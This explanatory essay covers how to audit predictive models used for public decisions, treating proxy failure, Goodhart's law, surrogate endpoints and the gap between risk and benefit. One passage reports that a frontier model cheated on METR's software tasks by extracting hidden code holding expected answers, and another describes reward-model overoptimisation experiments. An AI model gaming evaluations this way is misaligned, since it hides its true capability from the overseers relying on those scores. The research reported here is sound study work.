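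*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* identified 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025 and found wide variation in how researchers ran them. Nearly all reported AUC or similar measures, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against what clinicians found at the time. There are no formal guidelines, though Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration, is drafting some. Its paper *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes the lack of evidence on how systems perform locally as a major gap. The project's leader, Melissa McCradden, would like silent trials to become mandatory in medicine, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

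Some problems appear only on live data. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists unreliable inputs, and delays or alert volumes that make the system impractical. The same review notes that a silent trial can't show benefit, because nobody acts on the output. For the city, a silent trial would show how many families the model flags each month and how many of them caseworkers already know. It would not show which families need help unless someone also visited a sample of families, and any help the office gave families in the meantime would still alter their outcomes.

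The timing of a test matters because alerts can change the labels. The usual definition of sepsis in records requires a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. A live alert may prompt those orders and so help create a case that is then counted as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues recognised this risk in their 2026 study, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the second version went live. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on them for patient care.

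## Whether the proxy survives being optimised

A silent trial shows how well a model's scores match outcomes while nobody acts on the scores. Once an agency starts choosing people by score, the match can get much worse, even if the proxy tracked the goal closely in past data. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

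A proxy can fail when optimised because decisions based on it select the cases where it is wrong, because people change their behaviour to suit it, or because it omits a goal that suffers when an agency pursues the others. These problems have different remedies. For example, more careful record-keeping reduces errors but does not address an omitted goal.

### Selecting on noise

Suppose the city gives each family a score *U* = *G* + *N*, where *G* is the family's need and *N* is a random error from patchy records, with all three measured from their averages. Assume *G* and *N* are independent and normally distributed with the same variance.

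The average need of families with a score of *u* follows from symmetry. *G* and *N* have the same distribution, so swapping them changes nothing, and among families with a score of *u* both must have the same average. The two averages add up to *u*, so each is half of it:

E[*G* | *U* = *u*] = *u*/2

Families with a score of 4 have an average need of 2, and the other 2 is error. When the variances differ, a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, applies:

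E[*G* | *U* = *u*] = *u* × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*N*))

If the error has a quarter of the variance of need, families with a score of 4 have an average need of 3.2.

With noise of this kind, choosing more selectively still finds needier families. But the city may expect too much and then misjudge its programme. If need stays the same from year to year but the errors change, families chosen for a score of 4 will average 2 the following year even without help, and the office may credit its visits for the improvement.

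Selection on noise is hard to document because the people selected just turn out less extreme than expected. It could have happened to Tim Clifford, the New York teacher whose value-added score rose from 6 to 96 in a year. His teaching probably did not change that much, so a district that dismissed its lowest-scoring teachers in the first year would have dismissed him largely because of noise.

### When a few errors are very large

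The result is worse if most records are accurate but a few are badly wrong. Suppose 50 of the city's 10,000 families live in buildings where the database merges all the neighbours' records. This adds ten standard deviations of need to their scores, and every other score is exactly right. The table compares this with the earlier case, in which every score contains ordinary noise.

| | Ordinary noise in every score | Large error in 50 scores |
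|---|---|---|
| Correlation between score and need | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Average need of the 500 highest-scoring families | 1.5 standard deviations above average | 1.9 above average |
| Average need of the 50 highest-scoring families | 2.0 above average | No higher than average |

The score with the higher correlation is better for choosing 500 families but useless for choosing 50, because the 50 highest scores all belong to families with merged records.

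Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general result of this kind for heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. (An error of at most ten standard deviations is not strictly heavy-tailed, but it has the same effect on the top fifty.) They assume that *G* and *N* are independent and that *G* has a finite average. The error must be "subexponential", which roughly means that when two errors add up to a very large total, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. Extreme needs must also be much rarer than extreme errors, so that for some *p* > 1, *t*<sup>*p*</sup> P(*G* > *t*) / P(*N* > *t*) approaches zero as *t* grows. Then, as the cut-off *t* rises:

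E[*G* | *U* ≥ *t*] → E[*G*]

The selected families end up no needier than average. But if the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and need has no upper limit, their average need grows without limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They found the strong form when the goal has a fixed range and the error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. As the cut-off rises, the average goal value among the selected cases first increases, then falls back towards its starting value, and the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among those cases. A family with little need requires a larger error to pass the cut-off, and under a power law, the larger the required error, the further the actual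 error tends to exceed it. The highest scores therefore tend to go to less needy families.

From this case they derive a rough limit on selectivity. If the correlation between proxy and goal is *ρ*, selecting a smaller share of cases than √(1/*ρ*² − 1) may start to lower the selected group's average on the goal, although the group can still be better than a random one. The limit is about half of all cases for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% without passing the limit would require a correlation of 0.99995.

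Few agencies could meet that standard, but it is often too strict. When the goal also has a heavy tail, extreme scores more often reflect extreme values of the goal. In one such example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, selection became harmful only at about one case in four million, whereas the rule would have set the limit near one in 256. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, the proxy becomes more reliable among the highest scores.

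Most of these results assume that the error is unrelated to the goal. Kwa and colleagues give an example where the two are related. Records are exact for families with very high or very low need, but noisy for those within one standard deviation of the average. Although the noise is normal and therefore light-tailed, nearly all the highest scores go to families with middling need. The paper gives their average need in the limit as zero, while a direct calculation puts it at one standard deviation above average, but in both cases it stops growing. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which large errors occur mainly where the goal is small, and optimising the proxy pushes the goal to zero. An auditor therefore has to check whose records contain the errors as well as how large the errors are.

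### Responses to the score and missing goals

In the examples so far, the families did nothing differently because of the score. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a proposal that could have changed behaviour. The Life Years from Transplant (LYFT) score would have allocated donated kidneys according to how long each patient was likely to live after the operation. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant, so the score would have discouraged people with kidney disease from protecting their remaining kidney function.

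This argument is about incentives, not about what patients were observed to do. Few people would want their kidneys to fail sooner, since they might then need dialysis and would have no guarantee of a transplant. But the flaw was visible in the rule before anyone had used it, and no held-out test could have revealed it.

People can respond to a score without gaming it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, define gaming as socially undesirable behaviour that gets people outcomes they do not merit. This excludes using knowledge of an algorithm to become better qualified or to avoid an unjustified refusal. If a lender rewards paying bills on time and applicants start doing so, the proxy and the goal may improve together. They also argue that organisations often use the risk of gaming as an excuse for secrecy that hides poor design. If a supplier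 cites gaming as a reason for secrecy, an auditor should ask which input people could manipulate and how.

People can also change without intending to influence a score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The designers' measure underestimated this drift but still had a 0.8 correlation with the user's real satisfaction across 100,000 versions of the system. The version that did best on the measure scored 986 for real satisfaction, while the version with the highest real satisfaction scored 56,539. A test on a fixed dataset misses this problem because the recorded users do not react to the system under test.

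A proxy can also fail because it omits a goal, as cost did when hospitals used it instead of health need. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a simulation to show how optimisation makes an omission worse. A program monitored the blood sugar of simulated patients with type 1 diabetes and gave them insulin. Its designers cared about the patients' health, but the proxy prioritised saving money on insulin. Under an ordinary treatment policy, the proxy and the patients' health were correlated. When the researchers trained the program to maximise the proxy, it left patients with blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

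### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have the most experience in checking proxies against the effects of an action. A trial that counts deaths may take years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size.

In the best-known failure, drugs improved a surrogate, the number of extra heartbeats, but more than doubled the death rate. Heart-attack survivors with many extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide, which suppressed those beats, in the hope of saving lives. Investigators in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) first confirmed that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned patients to that drug or a placebo. They reported in 1991 that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared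 with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

Two years earlier, the statistician Ross Prentice had set out what a valid surrogate requires. His conditions are usually given as four criteria:

1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the true outcome.
3. The surrogate is associated with the true outcome.
4. Among patients with the same surrogate value, treated and untreated patients have the same outcomes.

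The last criterion requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Encainide and flecainide did not meet it because they could trigger fatal heart rhythms, which a count of suppressed beats did not reflect.

Statisticians call this general pattern the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment does harm. The treatment may affect the outcome by another route, as in CAST. The surrogate and the outcome may share a cause that the treatment does not change, such as damaged heart muscle. Or the treatment may improve the surrogate mainly in people whose outcome depends little on it.

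The city could produce the same paradox if it judged its visits by the number of cases opened afterwards. Families who find the visits threatening may stop asking for help. Case openings would then fall while need rose, even though fewer openings had coincided with less need in the past.

At the planning stage, an auditor can use Prentice's fourth criterion to ask how the planned action could change the proxy without changing the goal, or the goal without the proxy. Experienced staff can often answer this without any data. Testing the criterion is much harder, because the auditor needs the true outcome for comparable people who did and did not receive the action. Past decisions rarely provide such a comparison, so the test usually requires a randomised trial, and even a good trial covers only one action. A surrogate that works for one drug may fail for the next, so researchers also check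 across many trials whether larger effects on the surrogate go with larger effects on the outcome.

### Proxy validation at Meta

Technology companies run enough experiments to make this comparison routinely. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source framework that Meta uses to check proxies at four levels before relying on them.

| Level | Question | Example of a check |
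|---|---|---|
| Representativity | Do the cases with a known true outcome resemble the whole population? | Compare their characteristics, and reweight the sample if necessary |
| Unit | Does the proxy match the true outcome for individuals? | Calibration, AUC, average error |
| Estimate | Does the proxy give the same overall answer, such as a rate or the effect of a change? | Compare the two estimates and their direction |
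| Domain | Does the relationship hold across experiments, places or periods? | Predict the result of an experiment left out of the analysis |

Darmon and colleagues describe six uses at Meta, which adopted a proxy in four and rejected every candidate in the other two. They altered the published figures for confidentiality but say the relative sizes are unchanged.

One of the adopted proxies predicts nonpayment, which takes 60 days or more to observe. Meta checked the proxy's estimated effects against the observed ones in 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments. The proxy matched individuals' outcomes poorly, but its estimated effects followed the observed ones closely, with an *R*² of 0.82 and a slope of 0.98, and had the right direction in 23 of the 27 comparisons. It was less accurate at predicting the size of an effect in an experiment left out of the analysis, so Meta uses it to decide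 whether a change helps or hurts and waits for the actual outcome when the size matters.

That policy makes sense for product experiments, where random errors about individuals largely cancel out in the average. When an agency makes decisions about individuals, accurate results for other people don't help a family that misses a visit or a defendant who stays in jail because of an error. The unit level therefore matters most for these decisions, and this proxy failed several of the checks at that level.

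In one of the rejected cases, Meta wanted to estimate how many accounts on a messaging platform belonged to scammers. Experts had labelled about 42,000 accounts, but these came from a review queue full of already flagged accounts. In the labelled sample, 31.9% were scams. Reweighting the sample to resemble all accounts lowered the estimate to 3.0%. The three candidate proxies had seemed promising on flagged accounts, but after reweighting they caught only 17% to 32% of scams. With one of the proxies, a standard correction that assumes a representative sample gave a scam rate of 10.7%, more than three times the reweighted estimate. The reweighted estimate is also uncertain, because the labelled accounts covered only a narrow part of the population.

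Most public agencies could run the first two levels of checks on a few hundred well-chosen cases. Darmon and colleagues consider the results of the domain-level check unreliable with fewer than five past domains and typically want at least ten, but few child-welfare offices or courts have run ten experiments. The framework also tests for statistical agreement but does not identify what causes it. Past experiments cannot show whether a proxy will still work after product teams have spent a year choosing changes that raise it.

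### Controlled experiments with learned rewards

Developers of language models can study optimisation directly because they control how hard a system optimises. They often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores to improve the language model. The reward model is a proxy for what people want.

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as optimisation increases. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so a large reward model played their part and supplied the "true" scores. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its choices and used them as proxies. In one method, the language model wrote *n* answers to a question and the proxy picked its favourite. As *n* grew, the true score of the chosen answer rose at first and later fell. It followed the formula:

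true score = *ad* − *bd*²

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers depart from the model's usual ones, and *a* and *b* depend on the proxy. The true score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to its starting value at *d* = *a*/*b*. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula with *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Independent normal noise cannot explain the fall, because under the *u*/2 result the goal always rises with the proxy. Heavy-tailed noise might explain it, but Kwa and colleagues examined two other reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They suspect that the errors depend on the goal, so that answers with unusually inflated scores also tend to be bad.

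More training data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the amount of optimisation, whichever is smaller. Increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 therefore raises the maximum gain the data allow by only about 12%. Optimising beyond what the data support adds nothing and may do harm.

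Laidlaw and colleagues extended the evidence beyond text. They defined a proxy as a measure that correlates with the goal under an existing way of acting, the "base policy". In five settings, they trained a program to maximise such a proxy, then compared how the program and the base policy scored on the goal itself. Higher scores are better in every setting, and the traffic and blood-sugar scores are in thousands.

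| Setting | Fault in the proxy | True score, base policy | True score after optimising the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | −2.28 | −57.38 |
| Pandemic restrictions | Omits political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Blood-sugar control | Puts insulin cost ahead of health | −72.6 | −599.0 |
| Language model | Uses a smaller, less robust reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 |
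| Tomato-watering robot | Rewards standing where all plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 |

The true score fell in every setting. In the traffic simulation, self-driving cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps. This raised the average speed because cars on the motorway moved freely, but the others waited indefinitely. When the researchers penalised the programs for straying too far from the situations the base policy usually produced, the programs beat the base policy on the true score in all five settings.

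Frontier models now exploit scoring systems even in evaluations that were not designed to study this behaviour. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take a human, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete with a 50% success rate. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR does not regard any of these estimates as a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

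These results carry over only partly to decisions about people. A model that ranks 10,000 families does not find new ways to raise their scores, and choosing 50 of them is mild optimisation compared with picking one answer from 60,000. Only the families, the staff and the organisations that refer them could find new ways, and they are slower and have other things to do. The experiments are more relevant when an agency uses a program to choose a series of actions that improve a number, such as scheduling visits to reduce open cases, because the program itself can find the equivalent of a blocked on-ramp.

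### Checks before use

The auditor can start with the people the agency would select. The chart from the health-cost audit works here if it has finer bands near the top, such as the top fifty families, the next fifty and the next hundred. If average need levels off or falls in the highest bands, the agency should choose less selectively or look for errors in those records. The correlation between score and need within the top group is a poor substitute, because it falls even when nothing is wrong. With ordinary noise that has the same variance as need, the correlation drops from 0.71 across all families to about 0.28 among the top fifty, although those fifty are still much needier than average.

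This check requires measuring the goal directly for some families, and a random sample alone is not enough. In the example with 50 merged records, a random sample of 200 families has a 37% chance of including none of those records, and the score would then appear to match need perfectly. Visiting twenty of the fifty highest-scoring families would almost certainly expose the problem. The auditor should draw some families from the top scorers and some at random from everyone, and record each family's chance of being chosen so that the results can be reweighted.

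The sample also provides an estimate of the correlation *r* between score and goal, from which the auditor can calculate a guaranteed minimum gain. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a bound for programs that choose actions, and the same algebra works for selecting people from a list. With both measured in standard deviations, the score equals *r* times the goal plus √(1 − *r*²) times a leftover part that is uncorrelated with the goal. Selecting a share *s* of people can raise the average of the leftover part by at most √(1/*s* − 1). Therefore:

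gain in goal ≥ [gain in score − √((1 − *r*²)(1/*s* − 1))] / *r*

If scores are normally distributed, the top 50 of 10,000 families average about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the formula guarantees a gain only if *r* is above 0.98. For the top 1,000 families, the threshold is 0.81. If the formula gives a result below zero, selection may still succeed, but the correlation alone is no reason to expect it to. In the example with merged records, the formula's minimum gain and the actual gain are both exactly zero. The formula assumes that nobody changes their behaviour in response to the score.

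For that, the auditor needs a list of ways to raise the proxy without the goal. Caseworkers, call handlers and families who have dealt with the office are the best people to ask. For the city, the list might include:

- A family phones several times about the same problem, and each call counts as a new contact.
- A manager whose budget depends on caseload tells staff to log every enquiry.
- A school refers every absent pupil in order to pass on responsibility.
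- The database merges two households at one address.

The auditor can then make each change in copies of real files and run them through a prototype. If two extra phone calls move an ordinary family into the top fifty, the team should cap or remove that input. The auditor should also ask how the office would notice each change after launch. If the office cannot tell real cases from inflated ones, it could at least report its results both with and without the doubtful cases, as METR did.

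## Whether a correct prediction would improve the decision

Suppose the city's model passes every check so far, and the families at the top of its list are the most likely to fall into crisis. Visiting them could still be a poor use of caseworkers' time, because the model predicts what will happen to a family, not how much a visit would change that outcome.

### Risk and benefit

For example, an agency might have 100 places on a support programme and two groups of families, each large enough to fill them. In the first group, 60% will have a crisis without the programme and 58% with it. In the second, the figures are 30% and 15%. Giving all the places to the first group prevents 2 crises, giving them all to the second prevents 15, and drawing lots between the groups prevents 8.5 on average. A perfectly accurate risk model ranks the first group higher, so an agency that follows it prevents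 fewer crises than one that draws lots.

If *Y*(1) is the outcome with the intervention, just as *Y*(0) is the outcome without it, the expected benefit for a family with the recorded facts *X* is:

benefit = E[*Y*(0) | *X*] − E[*Y*(1) | *X*]

A risk model estimates only the first term. Perdomo (2023) explains in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* that an agency that wants the greatest total improvement should rank people by their expected benefit and fill its places from the top of the list. The second term is harder to estimate, and Perdomo warns that predicting how the benefit varies between people requires strong assumptions. An agency may only be able to compare a few broad groups, but that would be enough in the example above.

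Ranking by risk is still sound in several common situations. If the programme prevents the same share of crises in every group, the people at highest risk benefit most. For example, preventing a quarter of crises would mean 15 fewer per 100 places in the first group and 7.5 fewer in the second. If the programme instead lowers everyone's risk by the same number of percentage points, the order hardly matters, as long as the agency leaves out people with almost no risk to reduce.

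An agency may also aim to reach the people who are worst off, even if each place then achieves less. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) study this aim in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, with long-term unemployment as their main case. They measure a system by the share of the worst-off it finds and assume that a false alarm does no harm. Under that measure and assumption, ranking people by predicted outcome is right. The specification should state this aim, since a council that wants fewer crises overall may need to rank people differently.

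Finally, some actions have a known effect and cannot change the predicted event, though few decisions about people are like this. A road crew, for example, needs to know only whether a road will freeze, because grit works on ice and doesn't affect the weather.

### Predictions that come true because of the decision

Acting on a prediction can do harm and make the model look more accurate at the same time. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. A medical centre treats all its end-stage cancer patients with radiotherapy to relieve symptoms, but experts advise it to treat fewer because of the side effects. The centre decides to treat only those likely to live longest. Its model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and correctly predicts that patients with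 fast-growing tumours are less likely to survive. However, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from patients whom radiotherapy would have helped.

In a hypothetical example, 70 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 50 survive with it and 30 without. When the centre treats everyone, the model's AUC is 0.60. When the centre follows the model and withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more patients die within six months, but the AUC rises to 0.70 because the two groups' outcomes are further apart.

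Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a simplified setting, where doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses a single yes-or-no fact to divide patients into two groups. If the new rule treats only patients with a good predicted outlook, and treatment never makes the outlook worse, the AUC cannot fall. The rule does harm if doctors used to treat everyone and the patients who now go untreated would have benefited. This holds however accurate the model was on past data. Their simulations included harmful cases in which the AUC rose by more than 0.1, including some where the treatment worked about equally well in both groups.

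Bail could have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that higher bail can make a defendant more likely to reoffend. If a court sets high bail for defendants with high risk scores, some may reoffend because of the bail, and the court's records will then seem to confirm the scores.

A model's AUC can also fall because the model is helping patients. Suppose that, without treatment, 60 of 100 patients labeled high-risk and 20 of 100 labeled low-risk would have a heart attack. Doctors start treating the high-risk group, and its heart attacks fall to 30. The AUC drops from 0.71 to 0.57 because the two groups' heart attack rates are now closer. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw a model whose use had prevented 30 heart attacks.

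A change in AUC after launch therefore has no fixed meaning. In the simplified setting, its meaning depends on whom the rule treats and whom doctors treated before:

| New rule | Earlier practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat high-risk patients | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat high-risk patients | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients with a good outlook | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
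| Treat patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

Hospitals rarely treat all or none of their patients, and the mix of patients changes over time, so an auditor should use the table to decide what to investigate rather than to reach a final conclusion.

Calibration is no better as a safeguard. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after launch has not changed outcomes, because either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only where treatment has no effect. Poor calibration after launch shows that outcomes changed, but not whether they improved. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but 30% now survive. If the centre retrains the model on the new records, the model will predict 30% and look well calibrated again, which removes the sign that something went wrong.

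### The Wisconsin dropout warning system

Since 2012, Wisconsin's education department has run a system that predicts whether pupils in grades 5 to 8 will graduate from high school on time. It uses more than 40 facts about each pupil and labels about 11% of pupils high risk and 6% moderate risk. School staff can see the labels on a website, and the department recommends that they look at high-risk pupils first. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated the system in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, using data on about 215,000 pupils.

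The predictions were fairly good, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate and fewer than 70% of those labelled high. But among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, white pupils had scores near 0.35 and non-white pupils near 0.6. A low score means high priority, so a school that worked down the list would unfairly help white pupils before non-white pupils with the same risk.

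The researchers used a regression discontinuity design to test whether the labels helped pupils. The system labelled pupils just below its cut-off high-risk and those just above it moderate-risk. The two groups were otherwise nearly identical, so a jump in graduation at the cut-off would be an effect of the label. Among 1,888 pupils close to the cut-off, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Moving from a low to a moderate label raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

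These results do not show that the system failed, because the study had too few pupils near the cut-off to distinguish a gain of 5 points from no gain. A gain of that size would be large, about the same as the difference in graduation rates between a school at the state's 35th percentile and one at its 85th. The study also compares one label with another, so it provides little evidence about pupils far below the cut-off or about what schools would have done without the system.

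Randomised trials of similar systems have had discouraging results, though the trials were short. Perdomo and colleagues describe one from 2014 with 73 schools in three Midwestern states. After a year, the schools with a warning system had slightly less chronic absence, but no fewer suspensions or low grade averages. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

The researchers also asked whether Wisconsin needed predictions about individuals. They trained one model on all the available data and another only on facts about the school and district, such as class sizes, budgets and local incomes. Of the 11% of pupils whom the full model rated most at risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% for the school-and-district model. Wisconsin's districts are so segregated by income that a pupil's school is already a good guide to the pupil's prospects. Five schools out of more than 500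 account for a tenth of the pupils in the state who leave without a diploma.

Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the two lists would work equally well for choosing whom to help, assuming that help adds the same number of percentage points to the chance of graduating for any pupil who is not already almost certain to graduate. If help instead worked for one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise fail to graduate on time, it would rescue 4.9 per 100 pupils on the full model's list and 4.0 on the school list. According to The Markup (2023), Perdomo considers school or district data "equally reliable", which slightly overstates the case given the gap between 61% and 68%. The school list also misses struggling pupils in good schools. But it requires much less personal data, and the state can use it for measures that a list of individuals doesn't allow, such as paying for smaller classes.

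### The advising trial at Georgia State

A large randomised trial in US universities seems at first to contradict the Wisconsin result. Advisers in the trial planned degrees with students, received early alerts when students went off course, and contacted them before they asked for help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites a 7-percentage-point gain in graduation rate at Georgia State University, and *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), which studies advisers' use of such alerts there, also describes the effects as positive.

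Georgia State was one of eleven universities in the trial. According to the final evaluation, Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, the programme had no effect on graduation among all 10,037 students. After six years, 70% of both the treatment and control groups had graduated. At Georgia State, the rate rose from 61% to 68%, with a p-value of 0.018. If the programme had no effect anywhere, there would be about an 18% chance of a p-value that low at one or more of the eleven universities. The result is more credible than that figure suggests, because Georgia State led the project, which built on its own earlier reforms, and ran the programme for six years while the others stopped after three. Nearly all of the gain was among Black students, whose graduation rate rose from 55% to 70%.

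Ithaka S+R attributes the difference mainly to how universities carried out the programme. At Georgia State, the new adviser was the student's only adviser, while eight of the other universities added a second adviser to the existing one, and students were often unsure whom to see. Several universities had no working alert system for the first half of the programme, or had one in which advisers had to search the data themselves. Six had lost staff by the end of the second year, which raised caseloads well above the planned 150 students per adviser. Georgia State's advisers had better alerts and better services to refer students to, though they did not contact students more often than advisers elsewhere did.

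Comparing the Georgia State trial with the Wisconsin study is of limited use because their 95% intervals overlap almost completely, at about 1 to 13 points for Georgia State and −2 to 12 for Wisconsin. The studies differ most clearly in what happened after a warning. Georgia State students got a named adviser with time to follow up, while Wisconsin schools got a label on a website, and the researchers suspect that many schools lacked the guidance and money to act on it.

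The trial also doesn't show that prediction caused the results. Every student in the treatment group had an adviser regardless of any score, and Georgia State's control group also received some advising prompted by data. The trial compares intensive advising with ordinary advising, so an agency cannot cite it as evidence that buying a prediction model without the advisers would help.

### Net benefit

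Before launch, a team can check whether a model's correct flags are worth its false alarms. Net benefit, a measure that Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, puts both on one scale:

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *p*<sub>t</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>t</sub>)

TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false ones, and *n* the number of people the model scored. The threshold *p*<sub>t</sub> is the lowest risk at which the agency thinks it should act. If the council would accept up to nine unnecessary visits for each useful one, *p*<sub>t</sub> is 10% and each false flag counts one-ninth as much as a correct one.

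In the first section's example, the city's model flagged 400 of 10,000 families correctly and 950 wrongly. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.040 − 0.095/9 = 0.029, which is as good as finding 294 families with no false alarms. The model beats both visiting nobody, which has a net benefit of 0, and visiting everyone, which has a net benefit of −0.056. Suppose the office currently visits the 900 families with rent arrears, and 300 of them would have a case opened. That rule has a net benefit of 0.023, so switching to the model is as good as finding about 61 more families with no extra false alarms. The council can weigh this gain against the model's cost.

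The risk threshold for visiting a family depends on how well visits prevent crises. Suppose a visit costs 1 unit, a crisis costs 40, and visits prevent a quarter of crises. Visiting a family with a 10% risk then saves 0.10 × 0.25 × 40 = 1 unit, which just covers the visit, so the threshold is 10%. If visits prevent only a tenth of crises, the threshold rises to 25%, and the same 1,350 flags are worth as much as finding about 83 families with no false alarms, instead of 294.

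Net benefit gives every correct flag the same value, so it doesn't account for help working better for some people than for others. In the example with 100 places, the first group contains 60 families who will have a crisis and the second contains only 30. The first group therefore has the higher net benefit at every threshold, even though the programme does far more for the second. An auditor should ask for evidence of the action's effect in each group before relying on net benefit.

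### From the flag to the outcome

People who evaluate social programmes draw up a logic model, a diagram that connects an organisation's resources and activities to the results it wants. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* recommends the same for prediction models. It works best with a number at each step, even a rough one. For the city, it might look like this:

| Step | Share who reach it | Families per month |
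|---|---|---|
| The model flags the family | | 50 |
| The family would have had a case opened | 30% | 15 |
| A caseworker reaches the family | 80% | 12 |
| The family accepts help | 50% | 6 |
| A place is free | 33% | 2 |
| The help prevents the case | 50% | 1 |

All this work prevents one case a month. Raising the model's PPV from 30% to 40% would prevent one more case every three months, while clearing the waiting list would prevent two more every month. The council can work this out without a trained model, since it can fill in most of the table from its current caseload.

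The weakest step between a prediction and a better decision is often the staff's response. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that estimated which employment programme would help each jobseeker most. The tool predicted benefit rather than risk, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

The auditor can test that step before launch by giving caseworkers thirty past files with the model's flags and asking what they would do differently. If they would have visited the flagged families anyway, the model adds little. The auditor should also ask who will receive each flag, how many hours they have to act on it, what help they can offer, and how long families wait for that help. Appointment books and records of past referrals are better evidence than a manager's estimate. Checking how advisers would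 receive alerts at Georgia State's partner universities might have revealed some of the problems before any student joined the trial.

### A better model or more places

An agency can spend money on a better model or on helping more people. Perdomo compares the two with the prediction-access ratio, the gain from a small increase in places divided by the gain from a small improvement in prediction. In a simple linear model, the ratio is:

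prediction-access ratio = *γ* / *α*

Here *γ* is the correlation between predicted and actual benefit, and *α* is the share of the population that the agency can help. By the formula, 10% more places achieve roughly as much as a 10% higher correlation. If the city can help 50 of its 10,000 families and its predictions have a correlation of 0.40 with the actual benefit, five more places are worth about as much as raising the correlation to 0.44. The council can then compare the costs. Better predictions usually require more facts about each person, from surveys or tests, so they may well cost more than five places.

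Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for agencies that want to find the worst-off. In one example, an agency looks for the worst-off fifth of a population, can screen a fifth of the population, and has a model with an *R*² of 0.25. By their formula, it finds about 44% of that group. Screening two-fifths instead would find 69%, while raising *R*² to 0.45 would find only 54%. The gain from more screening is about 2.4 times as large, so the agency should choose the better model only if the extra screening costs more than 2.4 times as much as improving the model.

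Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call prediction "a first and last-mile effort" because small improvements matter most when a model explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. Most current systems fall in between, where adding capacity usually helps more than improving predictions. The researchers found the same pattern in records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers, even though the data did not satisfy the assumptions of their mathematical model.

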